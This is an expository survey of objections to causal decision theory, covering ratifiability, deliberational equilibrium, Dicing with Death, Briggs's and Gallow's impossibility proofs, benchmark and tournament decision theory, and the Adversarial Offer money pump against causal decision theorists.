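Causal theorists could amend CDT by forbidding options that are not ratifiable. This removes the bad advice in all the cases above but puts nothing in its place. Paul is forbidden both to press the button and to leave it alone, just as the agent is forbidden both to stay in Aleppo and to go to Damascus. Some philosophers accept that there are such rational dilemmas, in which an agent does wrong whatever she does. This is easier to accept in Death in Damascus, where the two cities are equally deadly, than in the psychopath button case, where Paul can simply ignore the button.

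One way to avoid dilemmas is to permit every option when none is ratifiable. Paul may then ignore the button, but he may also press it, which Egan thinks is irrational.

Lexical ratificationism is less permissive. It ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, and uses expected utility to rank the options within each group. Joyce discusses a similar principle, that an agent who knows she would regret choosing an option should not choose it if there is another she would not regret.

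In Egan's cases, no option is ratifiable, so the verdict depends only on which kind of expected utility ranks the options. If the theory uses causal expected utility, Paul should press when he starts out confident that he won't, which is no improvement. If it uses evidential expected utility, he should refrain and the agent should stay in Aleppo, as most people think. The theory still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is the only ratifiable option there.

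This compromise looks worse once we add a bad option that is ratifiable. Suppose the agent in Aleppo can also lock herself in a dungeon, where she will survive but be so miserable that the outcome has a utility of only 1. If Death predicts that she will do this, he arranges for her to die horribly in either city, with a utility of 0. Otherwise the payoffs are as before.

The dungeon is now her only ratifiable option. If she supposes she will choose it, both cities are worth 0, which is less than 1. Lexical ratificationism therefore requires her to choose the dungeon, although she could get 100 by staying at home. A defender can correctly say that an agent who is sure she will choose the dungeon has no reason to change her mind, but this doesn't explain why she should have settled on the dungeon in the first place.

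### Deliberating until nothing changes

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce think the problem arises because the agent stops deliberating too soon. Noticing that staying looks better than going gives her evidence about what she will do, and therefore about where Death is. She should use that evidence to re-evaluate her options, and keep doing so until another evaluation would make no difference.

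Skyrms's model from 1990 makes this precise. At each stage, the agent has a credence for each option she might take. She works out what each is worth, and also the value of her present state of mind, which is the average of these values weighted by her credences. She then becomes more confident that she will take the options that are worth more than this average. In one version of the rule,

new credence in A = old credence in A × (value of A ÷ average value).

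In the asymmetric case, suppose she begins 30% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth 800 and going 300, so their average, weighted by her credences, is 0.3 × 800 + 0.7 × 300 = 450. Her credence that she will stay rises to 0.3 × 800 ÷ 450, or about 53%. Now staying is worth about 567 and going about 533, so her credence rises again, to just under 55%. If she begins 90% confident instead, her credence falls to 67%, then to about 57%, and approaches 55% from above. At 55%, both options are worth 550, so she has no reason to lean further towards either.

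This answers the complaint that CDT's advice depends on an arbitrary starting point, since she ends up in the same place wherever she begins. (The exceptions are starting points at which she is already certain of what she will do, because the rule multiplies her credences and so cannot raise one from zero.)

Joyce doesn't regard this as a change to CDT, because he denies that CDT ever required the agent to act on her initial evaluation. On his view, CDT requires her to evaluate her options by her current beliefs, but she should act on the result only if she has taken account of all the available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause and is able to believe that she will do what maximizes expected utility.

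Her initial evaluation in the murder lesion meets neither condition. Her preference for shooting is evidence that she will shoot, and so that she has the lesion, but she hasn't yet taken that evidence into account. Her preference also depends on her thinking that she probably won't shoot, which she can't think if she ranks shooting first and expects to act rationally. On Joyce's favoured way of updating, shooting looks better only while her credence that she will shoot is below 40%.

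She comes to rest when her credence that she has the lesion is exactly 0.5, which makes shooting worth 0, the same as refraining. How confident she then is that she will shoot depends on how she updates her beliefs:

- Under "free" updating, she treats her growing inclination to shoot as something she has learned about herself, and keeps her beliefs about how likely she is to have the lesion given each act. She comes to rest 60% confident that she will shoot.
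- Under "constrained" updating, she keeps her beliefs about how often people with and without the lesion shoot. She comes to rest 40% confident.

Joyce compares these to libertarian and compatibilist views of free will. He leans towards constrained updating but says he has no principled argument against the alternative.

Joyce explains why, in the murder lesion, she can't reach the same state by choosing at random, as players do in game theory. Suppose she lets a fair coin decide whether she shoots, and agreeing to the toss gives her no evidence about the lesion. Her credence that she has it stays at 0.3. Shooting outright is then worth 4 and the toss only 2, so the toss isn't ratifiable. Joyce sums up his view as "Decision theory evaluates states of mind, not actions!" On this view, being torn between two acts is a state of mind and not a third act.

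*Tournament Decision Theory* raises the worry that this changes the subject, because the agent asked what to do and the theory specifies how confident she should be that she will do it. Joyce can reply, following David Velleman, that a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. Anyone who rejects that account of decisions still needs to explain what the agent should do.

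Joyce does give an answer, but not the one Egan wanted. Once deliberation settles, the agent may rationally take any option that she still has some credence she will take. In the murder lesion case she may shoot or refrain, and Joyce denies that refraining is the only rational choice. With the numbers used above, Paul's deliberation settles when he is about 10% confident that he will press the button. Pressing and refraining are then equally good, so he may press, but if he does, he will immediately think that he has probably killed himself.

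In the asymmetric case, indecision can also lead to worse results. If Death can foresee even how people like her resolve their indecision, those who stay 55% of the time average 0.55 × 100 = 55, whereas those who always stay get 100. Benchmark theory and tournament decision theory, two rival rules, are partly attempts to recommend staying without also recommending taking only one box in Newcomb's problem.

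### Whether Egan's cases add anything to Newcomb's problem

Arif Ahmed usually argues against CDT, but he doesn't think Egan has refuted it. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever argument Newcomb's problem and similar cases already provide against CDT.

The causalist argument that Paul should not press, though attractive, seems to rely on reasoning that causalists reject in Newcomb's problem. It tells Paul not to press because pressing would be evidence that he is a psychopath. Two-boxing is likewise evidence that the opaque box is empty, but causalists tell us to ignore that evidence because the contents are already settled. Whether Paul is a psychopath is already settled too.

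Causalists can answer that in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes still looks better by $1,000 after the agent has learned everything she can from her choice, so she has no reason to reconsider. In Egan's cases, what she learns from her choice reverses the ranking of her options. One can therefore think that this evidence matters for Paul but not in Newcomb's problem, without being an evidentialist.

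*Egan and Agents* separates the cases in a similar way while keeping most of EDT. Its test is to hold the hidden feature fixed, first one way and then the other, and ask whether EDT's choice still seems reasonable. In a case like the smoking lesion, abstaining fails because it is pointless whether or not the agent has the lesion. Refraining from pressing the button passes more easily, since it saves Paul's life if he is a psychopath. When EDT's choice fails, the paper proposes that the agent replace her conditional credences with fictive ones that are equal for every option, so that her choice no longer counts as evidence about the hidden feature. The proposal fits people's judgments about both kinds of case, but the agent has to calculate with credences she knows are not hers.

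In *Push the Button* (2012), Ahmed defends CDT's verdict more directly. He argues that if the popular intuition about such cases is right, then preferences must violate transitivity in another case. He considers this untenable and concludes that such cases do not refute CDT. Anyone who wants to keep the intuition must either find a fault in the derivation or join critics of transitivity such as Temkin, and most decision theorists would be reluctant to give up transitivity.

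### Dicing with Death

In 2014, Ahmed published his own counterexample, Dicing with Death, which adds one option to the original Death in Damascus. For a small fee, the agent can have a merchant toss a fair coin to decide where she goes. Death can predict whether she will accept, but not how the coin will land.

With a fee of 1 and a perfect predictor of her choices, EDT values each city at 0 and the coin at 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499, so it recommends the coin, as nearly everyone would. Ahmed compares the situation to a high-stakes game of hide-and-seek, where you do better against someone who can't predict where you will hide.

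CDT never recommends the coin. If d is the agent's credence that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000d and going is worth 1,000(1 − d). These add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is worth 500 or more. The coin is worth 499 whatever d is, so choosing a city outright always looks better.

Requiring ratifiability doesn't change this. If she supposes she will buy the coin, she must think Death is equally likely to be in either city, and then she could save the fee by going straight to one of them. No option is ratifiable, so a theory that permits only ratifiable options forbids all three. Equilibrium deliberation seems to end with her evenly divided between the cities and certain that she won't buy the coin.

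The calculation can consider how the coin lands even when she doesn't buy the toss because, as *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) points out, the merchant can toss it whether or not she accepts. Lu defends CDT on other grounds, by asking how Death makes his forecasts. Lu argues that once we explain how Death can foresee every human choice but not a coin toss, it is no longer clear that the agent should pay. Lu concludes that causalists can sometimes accept the counterintuitive verdict. But the agent's fate depends only on how forecasts and choices are matched, and she may know from Death's record that they match well without knowing why.

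A blog post that is also called *Dicing with death*, whose author is a self-described friend of CDT, asks what exactly Death can predict. If the agent ends up evenly divided, something other than reasoning has to tip her one way or the other. Ahmed's example requires Death to foresee the result of that but not of the coin toss. The post works out the average results for all four possibilities, which are as follows when survival is worth 1,000 and the fee is 1:

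| What Death can foresee | Following CDT | Following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 500 | 499 |
| Only the coin | 500 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 499 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, and EDT does better only in the third, Ahmed's case. Evidentialists can reply that a theory should get all the cases right, and that the third row is still a problem for CDT.

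The post therefore looks more closely at the third row and argues that even indecision is unstable there. If the agent is undecided between the cities and Death can foresee how her indecision will end, she is certain to die, so both cities and the coin look better than remaining undecided. CDT then permits no choice and no state of indecision. The post concedes that this is awkward but suggests that the intuition in favour of the coin comes from assuming that some option must be rational. EDT would recommend the coin even if the agent had to give up both arms for it. But if she is confident that she will do so, she should notice that she could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep her arms. Still, the post allows that we might rank states that are not equilibria by their expected utility, in which case deciding to buy the coin ranks first.

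*Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends FDT, argues instead that the example shows CDT considers too few of the ways the world might depend on what the agent does. FDT treats Death's forecast as depending on the output of her decision procedure, so going straight to either city looks fatal and the coin is worth buying.

Spencer and Wells describe a related case without a coin, called the Frustrater. The agent may take an envelope containing $40, a red box or a blue box. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. If he expected her to take one box, he put all $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. At least one box must have an expected value of $50 or more, so CDT rejects the envelope. People who take the envelope always get $40, and people who take a box nearly always get nothing.

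Causalists usually answer the argument from wealth by saying that the predictor left more money for the people who ended up richer. That reply is less convincing in the Frustrater, where the predictor leaves $100 in the boxes for everyone. The people who leave with nothing could have had $100 by taking the other box, while the people who take the envelope could have had at most $50.

Borchert's *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* (2023) offers causalists another defence. The agent may know from the predictor's record how likely each forecast is given each choice, but she can't work out the unconditional probability of each forecast from this, and Borchert thinks she shouldn't have a precise credence about it. Without one, she can't use CDT to calculate an expected value for either box, so CDT doesn't imply that taking the envelope is irrational. The same reasoning would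 rule out an expected-value calculation in Newcomb's problem, where causalists would have to rely on dominance instead.

Whether this justifies taking the envelope depends on how an agent with imprecise credences should choose. On any precise credence she could adopt, at least one of the boxes is worth $50 or more, so the envelope is never the best option. A rule that permits only options that are best on some such credence would therefore still forbid taking it.

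## Briggs's and Gallow's impossibility proofs

Many philosophers would like a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT does, and not pressing the psychopath button, as EDT does. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, argues that the counterexamples to CDT, EDT and a third theory that gives both of these verdicts are no accident. Briggs also proves that no decision theory can satisfy two attractive conditions at once. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, proves that a theory whose advice doesn't change as the agent makes up her mind must violate a form of the sure-thing principle.

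### Future selves as voters

Briggs treats a decision as an election in which the options are the candidates and the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option she might choose. In Death in Damascus, one voter has just decided to stay in Aleppo and the other has just decided to go to Damascus. Both want what the agent wants now, but each has updated on her own choice as evidence of where Death will be. Each therefore expects to find Death in the city she chose and prefers the other city.

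Let V(Y | X) be the value of option Y to the voter who has chosen X:

V(Y | X) = sum over all states S of Cr(S | X) × u(Y, S).

EDT ranks each option X by V(X | X), the value that the voter who chose X assigns to it. CDT averages the values that all the voters assign to X, weighting each voter by the agent's present credence that she will become that voter.

Briggs adopts Richard Jeffrey's slogan "Choose for the person you expect to become once you have chosen" as a motto. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that this is terrible advice about addictive drugs. Another replied that Briggs is concerned with choices that change what the agent believes, not what she wants.

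### Unanimity against self-sovereignty

Abelard Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory*, restates Briggs's two conditions in terms of the voters' values:

- Unanimity, a version of what economists call the Pareto condition: if V(A | X) ≥ V(B | X) for every option X, and V(A | X) > V(B | X) for at least one, the theory ranks A above B.
- Self-sovereignty: suppose that the voter who chose A gives every option the same value in one decision as in another, and so does the voter who chose B. Then the theory ranks A above B in one decision if and only if it does so in the other.

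Two-boxers should welcome unanimity, because in Newcomb's problem both voters think that two boxes are worth $1,000 more than one, so a theory that recommends one box violates the principle. The idea behind self-sovereignty is that a comparison of A with B should depend on how things will look to the agent if she chooses A or B, not on how they would look to her if she chose a third option.

An invented example can prove that the conditions conflict. A perfect predictor has prepared three boxes, A, B and C, and the agent may take one. Box C is always empty. If the predictor expected the agent to take A or B, he put $100 in both A and B. If he expected the agent to take C, he put $100 in only one box, which is A in one version of the decision and B in the other.

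| | Voter who chose A | Voter who chose B | Voter who chose C, if he favours A | Voter who chose C, if he favours B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Box B | $100 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Box C | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When he favours A, two voters are indifferent between A and B and the third prefers A, so unanimity requires the theory to rank A above B. When he favours B, unanimity requires the reverse ranking. But the values of the voters who chose A and B don't change between the two versions, so self-sovereignty requires the theory to rank A above B in both or in neither. No theory can therefore satisfy both unanimity and self-sovereignty.

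EDT counts A and B as equally good in both versions, which respects self-sovereignty but violates unanimity. CDT prefers whichever box the predictor favours, as long as the agent has some credence that she will choose C. That respects unanimity but lets the C-voter decide between A and B. Neither verdict seems bad here, because anyone who takes A or B gets $100, but the same violations do more harm in other decisions.

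The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats Arrow's theorem as a consequence of "ordinalist" assumptions, and one can often avoid it by letting voters report how strongly they prefer one candidate to another. The same remedy doesn't work against Briggs's proof, as a commenter in the online discussion wondered if it might, because the voters in the proof already report cardinal values and the theory may use them in any way. Self-sovereignty applies only when all the numbers from the two relevant voters are the same, so there is no further information about preference strength to distinguish the two versions.

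Briggs thinks the conflict rarely matters in practice. When a choice is no evidence about the state, all the voters have the same credences and so agree on the value of each option. The election is then unanimous, and every plausible theory recommends the same option. Briggs argues that most decisions are like this by appealing to the tickle defence, which requires agents to know enough about their own beliefs and desires before they choose.

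### Benchmark theory

The third theory that Briggs discusses is benchmark theory, which Ralph Wedgwood defended in 2013. It scores an option by how far it exceeds the average option in the eyes of the voter who chose it:

BT(X) = V(X | X) − the average of V(Y | X) over all options Y.

Wedgwood actually sets a benchmark for each state, but Podgorski notes that the two versions are equivalent when the benchmark is an average.

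In Newcomb's problem, each voter values taking two boxes at $1,000 more than taking one, so the benchmark is always halfway between those two values. Two-boxing scores $500 and one-boxing scores −$500, however accurate the predictor is.

Benchmark theory also recommends staying in Aleppo when the agent would rather die at home. If she stays, she values staying at 100 and going at 1,000. If she goes, she values going at 0 and staying at 1,100. The benchmark in each case is the average of the two values, 550, so staying scores 100 − 550 = −450 and going scores 0 − 550 = −550.

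The problem arises when the agent has a third option. In one of Podgorski's cases, she can also go to Babylon, where Death's relatives are holding a reunion. If either she or Death goes there, the relatives will catch her and hand her over to him, wherever the other one goes.

| | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
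| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Babylon is never better than either of the other cities, and it is worse unless Death predicted it. If Death predicts perfectly, the benchmark for both Aleppo and Damascus is about 366, so Aleppo scores about −266 and Damascus about −366. Babylon scores 0, because someone who goes there thinks all three cities are equally bad. Benchmark theory therefore recommends Babylon.

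Briggs's theorem guarantees that such cases exist. Benchmark theory scores each option using only the values of the voter who chose it, so it satisfies self-sovereignty and has to violate unanimity somewhere. Here nobody prefers Babylon, and two of the three voters think it is worse than either alternative.

A bad option can also change what benchmark theory recommends without being recommended itself. Suppose instead that going to Babylon gives the agent 100 if Death predicted Aleppo and −500 otherwise, and that Death waits in Aleppo if he predicted Babylon. The scores are then −300 for Aleppo, −200 for Damascus and −700 for Babylon. Benchmark theory now recommends Damascus, though it would recommend Aleppo if Babylon were not available.

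Wedgwood answers by excluding options that don't deserve to be taken seriously, including dominated ones, before calculating the benchmarks. Podgorski objects that EDT could use the same filter to get two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Briggs objects that the critic can make the bad option very slightly better. Suppose that going to Babylon is worth a tiny fraction more than −1 if Death predicted Babylon. Babylon is then no longer dominated, so the filter doesn't exclude it, and Wedgwood's theory recommends it again. It is hard to believe that such a small improvement could turn an option the agent should ignore into one she must choose.

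### Stability against the sure-thing principle

Gallow objects to the way CDT's advice changes in cases like Death in Damascus. He thinks a permission isn't genuine if the theory withdraws it whenever someone acts on it.

He calls a theory stable if it gives a complete and transitive ranking of the options using only the utility of each option in each state and the probability of each state given each option. So a stable theory can't use the agent's credences about what she will do. EDT and benchmark theory are both stable.

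His version of the sure-thing principle applies to any proposition E whose truth the choice doesn't affect. If A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E is false, then A is at least as rational as B outright if and only if A is at least as rational as B on the supposition that E is true. CDT satisfies this principle.

The proof needs two further premises:

- An option is irrational if every alternative is sure to beat it. More exactly, for each alternative there is a number such that the option is worth less than that number in every state and the alternative is worth more than it in every state. This is weaker than ordinary dominance, and even EDT satisfies it.
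- Some agents are neutral about risk, so they treat an even chance of $100 like a certain $50. For them, a stable theory should give the same ranking when we replace uncertain prizes with their expected values. It follows that the ranking depends only on the values V(Y | X).

Two decisions between a left box and a right box illustrate the proof, using numbers chosen for convenience. A perfect predictor has forecast which box the agent will take, and he normally puts $100 in the other one.

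In the error case, whichever box she takes, there is a 20% chance that a mistake put $100 in the left box and nothing in the right. If there was a mistake, she should take the left box. If there wasn't, the two boxes are in the same position, so on a stable theory they must be equally good. By the sure-thing principle, the left box is better overall.

In the split case, nobody makes mistakes, but if the predictor forecast she would take the left box, there is a 40% chance that he put $50 in each box. If he split the money, the boxes are equally good. If he didn't, they are in the same position as before, so they are equally good. By the sure-thing principle, they are equally good overall.

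Now compare the expected values:

| | Supposing she takes the left box | Supposing she takes the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | $20 | $100 |
| Right box | $80 | $0 |

This table is correct for both cases. In the error case, someone who takes the left box gets $100 only if there was a mistake, so her expected payoff is 0.2 × $100 = $20. In the split case, she gets $50 only if he split the money, so her expected payoff is 0.4 × $50 = $20. A stable theory must therefore rank the boxes the same way in both cases, but the sure-thing principle requires different rankings, so at least one of the premises must be rejected.

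CDT avoids the contradiction because its verdicts can depend on the agent's credence that she will take the left box, whereas a stable theory's verdicts cannot. In the error case, the boxes are equally good given no mistake only if this credence is 0.5, and then the left box is worth $60 overall and the right box $40. In the split case, the boxes are equally good given no split only if the credence is 0.625, and then both are worth $50 overall.

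Evidentialists can also accept the result. In the split case, taking the left box is evidence that the predictor split the money. Their stricter sure-thing principle applies only to events that are probabilistically independent of the choice, so it doesn't require the boxes to be equally good. EDT recommends the left box because, conditional on being chosen, the left box is worth $20 and the right box is worth nothing. Gallow's proof is therefore most awkward for people who want a stable successor to CDT. They agree with CDT that evidence about things the choice doesn't affect is no reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they now have to let such evidence matter in the split case.

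They might hope to keep a weaker sure-thing principle, which applies only when A and B lead to the same outcome if E is false. Gallow's second proof rules this out too. It relies on the stronger premise that, if every alternative is sure to beat an option, one can delete that option and choose among the rest as if it had never been there.

He supports the premise with an example. The agent must open one of three doors:

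- Door P contains $100.
- Door X costs her $100.
- Door Q contains $101 if a perfect predictor forecast that she would open X, and nothing otherwise.

If she is more than about 99% confident that she will open X, CDT recommends Q. But she has no reason to open X, and if she doesn't open it, Q is certainly empty. People look for stable theories largely because they dislike advice like this, so they should accept the premise.

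The second proof uses a prize behind one of three other doors, A, B and C, where the chances depend on which door she opens:

| | Prize behind A | Prize behind B | Prize behind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She opens A | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| She opens B | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| She opens C | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

The doors are in symmetrical positions, so a stable theory counts them as equally good. If the prize is behind C, choosing either A or B wins nothing. The weak principle therefore implies that A and B are also equally good on the supposition that the prize isn't behind C.

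On that supposition, C is worthless, and she can delete it. If she opens A, the chance that the prize is behind A is now 2/5 and behind B is 3/5. If she opens B, the chances are 1/3 and 2/3. Either way, A is worth less than half the prize and B more than half, so B must be better than A. That contradicts the earlier conclusion that they are equally good.

Letting the agent deliberate to an equilibrium, as Skyrms and Joyce propose, doesn't prevent violations of the principle either. Gallow constructs a stable theory of this kind that violates both versions of the principle. It permits any option that has positive probability in at least one equilibrium. Skyrms's and Joyce's own theories don't count as stable, because their advice can depend on where deliberation starts, but Gallow says they violate the principle too.

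### Tournament decision theory

Podgorski proposes a theory that gives up the independence of irrelevant alternatives. When there are only two options, it compares how much better or worse each looks than the other once the agent has chosen it. Option X beats option Y if

V(X | X) − V(Y | X) > V(Y | Y) − V(X | Y).

In the asymmetric Damascus case, someone who stays expects to do 900 worse than if she had gone, and someone who goes expects to do 1,100 worse than if she had stayed. Staying is the better choice because she will regret it less. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the better choice because, whether she takes one box or two, she expects two-boxing to yield $1,000 more than one-boxing.

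This rule agrees with benchmark theory for two options, but Podgorski shows why it is hard to extend to three. Suppose we want to give each option an overall score based on the voters' values, without letting a third option affect which of two others scores higher. Suppose also that the A-voter and the C-voter both value options A and C at the same number, p. The comparison between A and C depends only on these four equal values, so A and C must have the same score. Any other option B therefore compares with A exactly as it compares with C.

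But the B-voter may value A and C differently, and the A-voter and C-voter may disagree about B. Since these differences can't affect the comparison, it can depend only on V(A | A) and V(B | B), the values EDT uses. Podgorski concludes that EDT is the only reasonable theory that meets these requirements.

His solution is to compare every pair of options by the rule above, instead of giving each option an overall score. He then permits the options in the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside the group. In the reunion case, Aleppo beats Damascus by 200 and Babylon by 101, so the agent should stay at home. In Dicing with Death, the coin beats both cities.

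The price appears in a case devised by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. A perfect demon has predicted which of three crates the agent will choose:

| | Demon predicts A | Demon predicts B | Demon predicts C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B beats A by 1, C beats B by 1, and A beats C by 1,000. Since the results form a cycle, tournament decision theory permits all three crates. But without C, it would forbid A. Adding C therefore makes A permissible, although it doesn't improve A's payoffs.

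Podgorski thinks this violation is tolerable. The match between A and B has the same result whether or not C is available, and it seems reasonable that no crate is clearly the best when each loses to another. He finds it less plausible that a self-aware causal theorist must choose C, as Hare and Hedden argue. He also proves that his theory avoids the worst results of benchmark theory. On his theory, adding an impermissible option never changes which other options are permissible, and a dominated option is never the only permissible one.

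An evidentialist will be less impressed, since people who choose A get 1,000 and people who choose B or C get nothing. The same disagreement arises with two options. Suppose a predictor puts $10,000 in box A if he expects the agent to take it. If he expects her to take box B, he puts $1,000 in box B and also pays $1 million into her bank account, which she keeps whatever she does. Tournament decision theory recommends A, because taking it gains her $10,000 and taking B gains her only $1,000. With a reliable predictor, the people who take B are about $1 million richer. Podgorski replies that the only reason to favour B is that taking it is good news about something outside her control, and that causalists reject this reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

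### Managing news about improvement

Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, published in 2020, had already proposed a different way of combining the same pairwise comparisons. He distinguishes two kinds of news that a choice can bring. One is about what the world already contains, such as a million dollars in a box, and the agent should ignore it. The other is about how much her choice will improve on what the world contains, and she shouldn't ignore that. The strength of her reason to prefer A to B is

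N(A, B) = [V(A | A) − V(B | A)] − [V(B | B) − V(A | B)].

This is the margin by which A beats B in Podgorski's theory. But Gallow thinks rational preferences cannot form a cycle, so he needs a way to break the cycles these reasons produce.

His method comes from a voting rule by Nicolaus Tideman. The agent lists her pairwise reasons from strongest to weakest and adopts each preference in turn, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those she has already adopted. Suppose she may take one of three boxes, P, Q or R. A predictor who is right 80% of the time put $150 in P if he predicted Q, $100 in Q if he predicted R, and $50 in R if he predicted P. Her reason to prefer P to Q has strength 115, her reason to prefer Q to R has strength 80, and her reason to prefer R to P has strength 15. She adopts the two stronger preferences and drops the weakest, so she takes P. If some reasons tie,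 she considers every acceptable way of breaking the ties and may choose any option that ranks first under at least one of them.

Gallow proves that adding duplicate options never changes how his theory ranks the others, which is another advantage over CDT. Suppose five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and one leads to Damascus. If the agent always starts out thinking she is equally likely to take any available option, the four extra roads raise her credence that she will go to Aleppo from 1/2 to 5/6. In some decisions this reverses CDT's advice about which city to visit.

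He gives up causal dominance. In an example from Spencer and Wells, the agent points to a black box or a white box and receives what is inside. A predictor put $100 in the box he expected her not to point to. His predictions are always accurate for people who point with their left hand, but only half the time for people who point with their right. Using the right hand costs $1.

Whatever the predictor did, the agent gets $1 more by pointing to a given box with her left hand than with her right. But people who use their left hand get nothing, while people who use their right get $49 on average. Gallow's theory recommends the right hand. The agent's reason to save the $1 fee for using her right hand has a strength of only 2, whereas her reason to point to one box with her right hand rather than the other with her left has a strength of 98. These reasons form a cycle, so she gives up the weaker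 ones. On Podgorski's rule, the same cycle makes all four options permissible, including the two left-handed ones, which always pay nothing.

Gallow defends the loss by arguing that dominance gives the agent a reason against an option, but other reasons can outweigh it. If she points with her left hand, she is certain that she could have got more by pointing to the other box. Every option in the example therefore has a better alternative.

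He compares this to a case in which God asks someone to name a number and gives her that many days in heaven. Every number is worse than a larger one, but she must still name one, so the existence of a better option can't rule out a choice. The comparison is imperfect because the heaven case has infinitely many options and no best one, while the agent with the boxes has only four. A causalist who thinks that one of the four must be best, given how the boxes are actually filled, can still insist that paying the dollar is a mistake.

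## A seller who profits from causal decision theorists

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist ends up with less money than an evidentialist, but she doesn't pay anyone. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a sale, called the Adversarial Offer, in which a causalist pays more than she gets back on average, although she could decline to buy and lose nothing.

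A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Whatever he does, there is a 75% chance that she predicted it. He knows all this. His gains and losses, after paying for the box, are as follows:

| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted neither |
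|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p1, p2 and p0 be his credences that she predicted B1, B2 and neither. B1 contains money if she predicted B2 or neither, and B2 contains money if she predicted B1 or neither, so

Cr(money in B1) + Cr(money in B2) = (p2 + p0) + (p1 + p0) = 1 + p0.

Since the two credences add up to at least 1, he must give at least one box a probability of 0.5 or more of containing $3. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to him, and it costs $1. Buying it therefore has an expected gain of at least $0.50, compared with $0 for buying nothing, so under CDT he should buy a box.

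But if the buyer takes a box, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted this and left it empty. The box contains 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so he loses an average of $0.25. EDT uses these figures from the start and recommends buying neither box. Once he has paid, the buyer also expects to lose money, because his purchase is evidence that the box is empty.

The argument assumes that the buyer cares only about how much money he makes on average, and that he has no coin or other random device whose result the seller can't predict. The seller must also forbid him to buy both boxes, because together they always contain at least $3. Her accuracy can be lower than 75%. If it is 0.5 + ε, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in each box she fills. With an accuracy of 60%, for example, she could use $2.20. Under CDT, the expected value of one of the boxes would be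 $1.10 or more, but the box he buys would contain only $0.88 on average.

Causalists can't blame this loss on a lack of opportunity, because whenever the buyer opens an empty box, the other box contains $3.

Tournament decision theory, which avoids some of CDT's other problems, also recommends buying. Someone who buys B1 expects to do $0.25 worse than if he had bought nothing. Someone who buys nothing thinks B1 is at least 75% likely to be full, so he expects to do at least $1.25 worse than if he had bought it. Buying B1 wins the comparison because its expected shortfall is smaller.

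### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. If he refuses, he faces the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday.

On Monday, he knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, though he may not know which. He treats this purchase like any other future event and expects the seller to have foreseen it. He expects to lose $0.25 if the sale goes ahead, so, following CDT, he pays the $0.20. He is certain to lose that amount, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This is a Dutch book, a series of deals that guarantees a loss to an agent who finds each of them acceptable.

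The two-stage version requires the buyer to know about both offers in advance, to know which theory he will follow on Tuesday, and to be unable to bind himself on Monday to buy nothing. The seller doesn't have to predict what the buyer will do on Monday. It doesn't matter which theory the buyer follows on Monday, since an evidentialist who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would foresee the same purchase and also pay.

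One objection is that in a genuine Dutch book, the bookmaker knows no more than the victim. The seller can avoid this objection by having someone else make the prediction and fill the boxes, and by never looking inside.

### Whether the buyer can be unpredictable

A causalist might reply that nobody could predict such a buyer well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that most people are somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller who had its code could predict it perfectly, and it would be strange to conclude that no such program can follow CDT.

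Neal gives a reason to take the reply seriously. In discussing a two-stage problem of Ahmed's, in which people choose between boxes and then bet on whether the predictor was right, he imagines someone who can press a button to switch between two choices until a timer runs out. If each choice makes the other look better, she may keep pressing, and her final choice may depend on the exact timing of the last few presses. A predictor who relies on facts such as her education could hardly foresee that choice.

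A causalist who wavers between B1 and B2 might be just as hard to predict. But to be safe from the seller, he would have to be completely unpredictable, because she can profit from any accuracy above 50% by adjusting the amount in the boxes. Even a slight tendency to choose the left box would let her profit.

Suppose the buyer has a coin and the seller can't predict how it will land. The buyer can then toss it to choose a box and gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin, just as it never recommends the coin in Dicing with Death. It permits the toss only when the buyer values the boxes equally, and even then he could break the tie another way, such as alphabetically.

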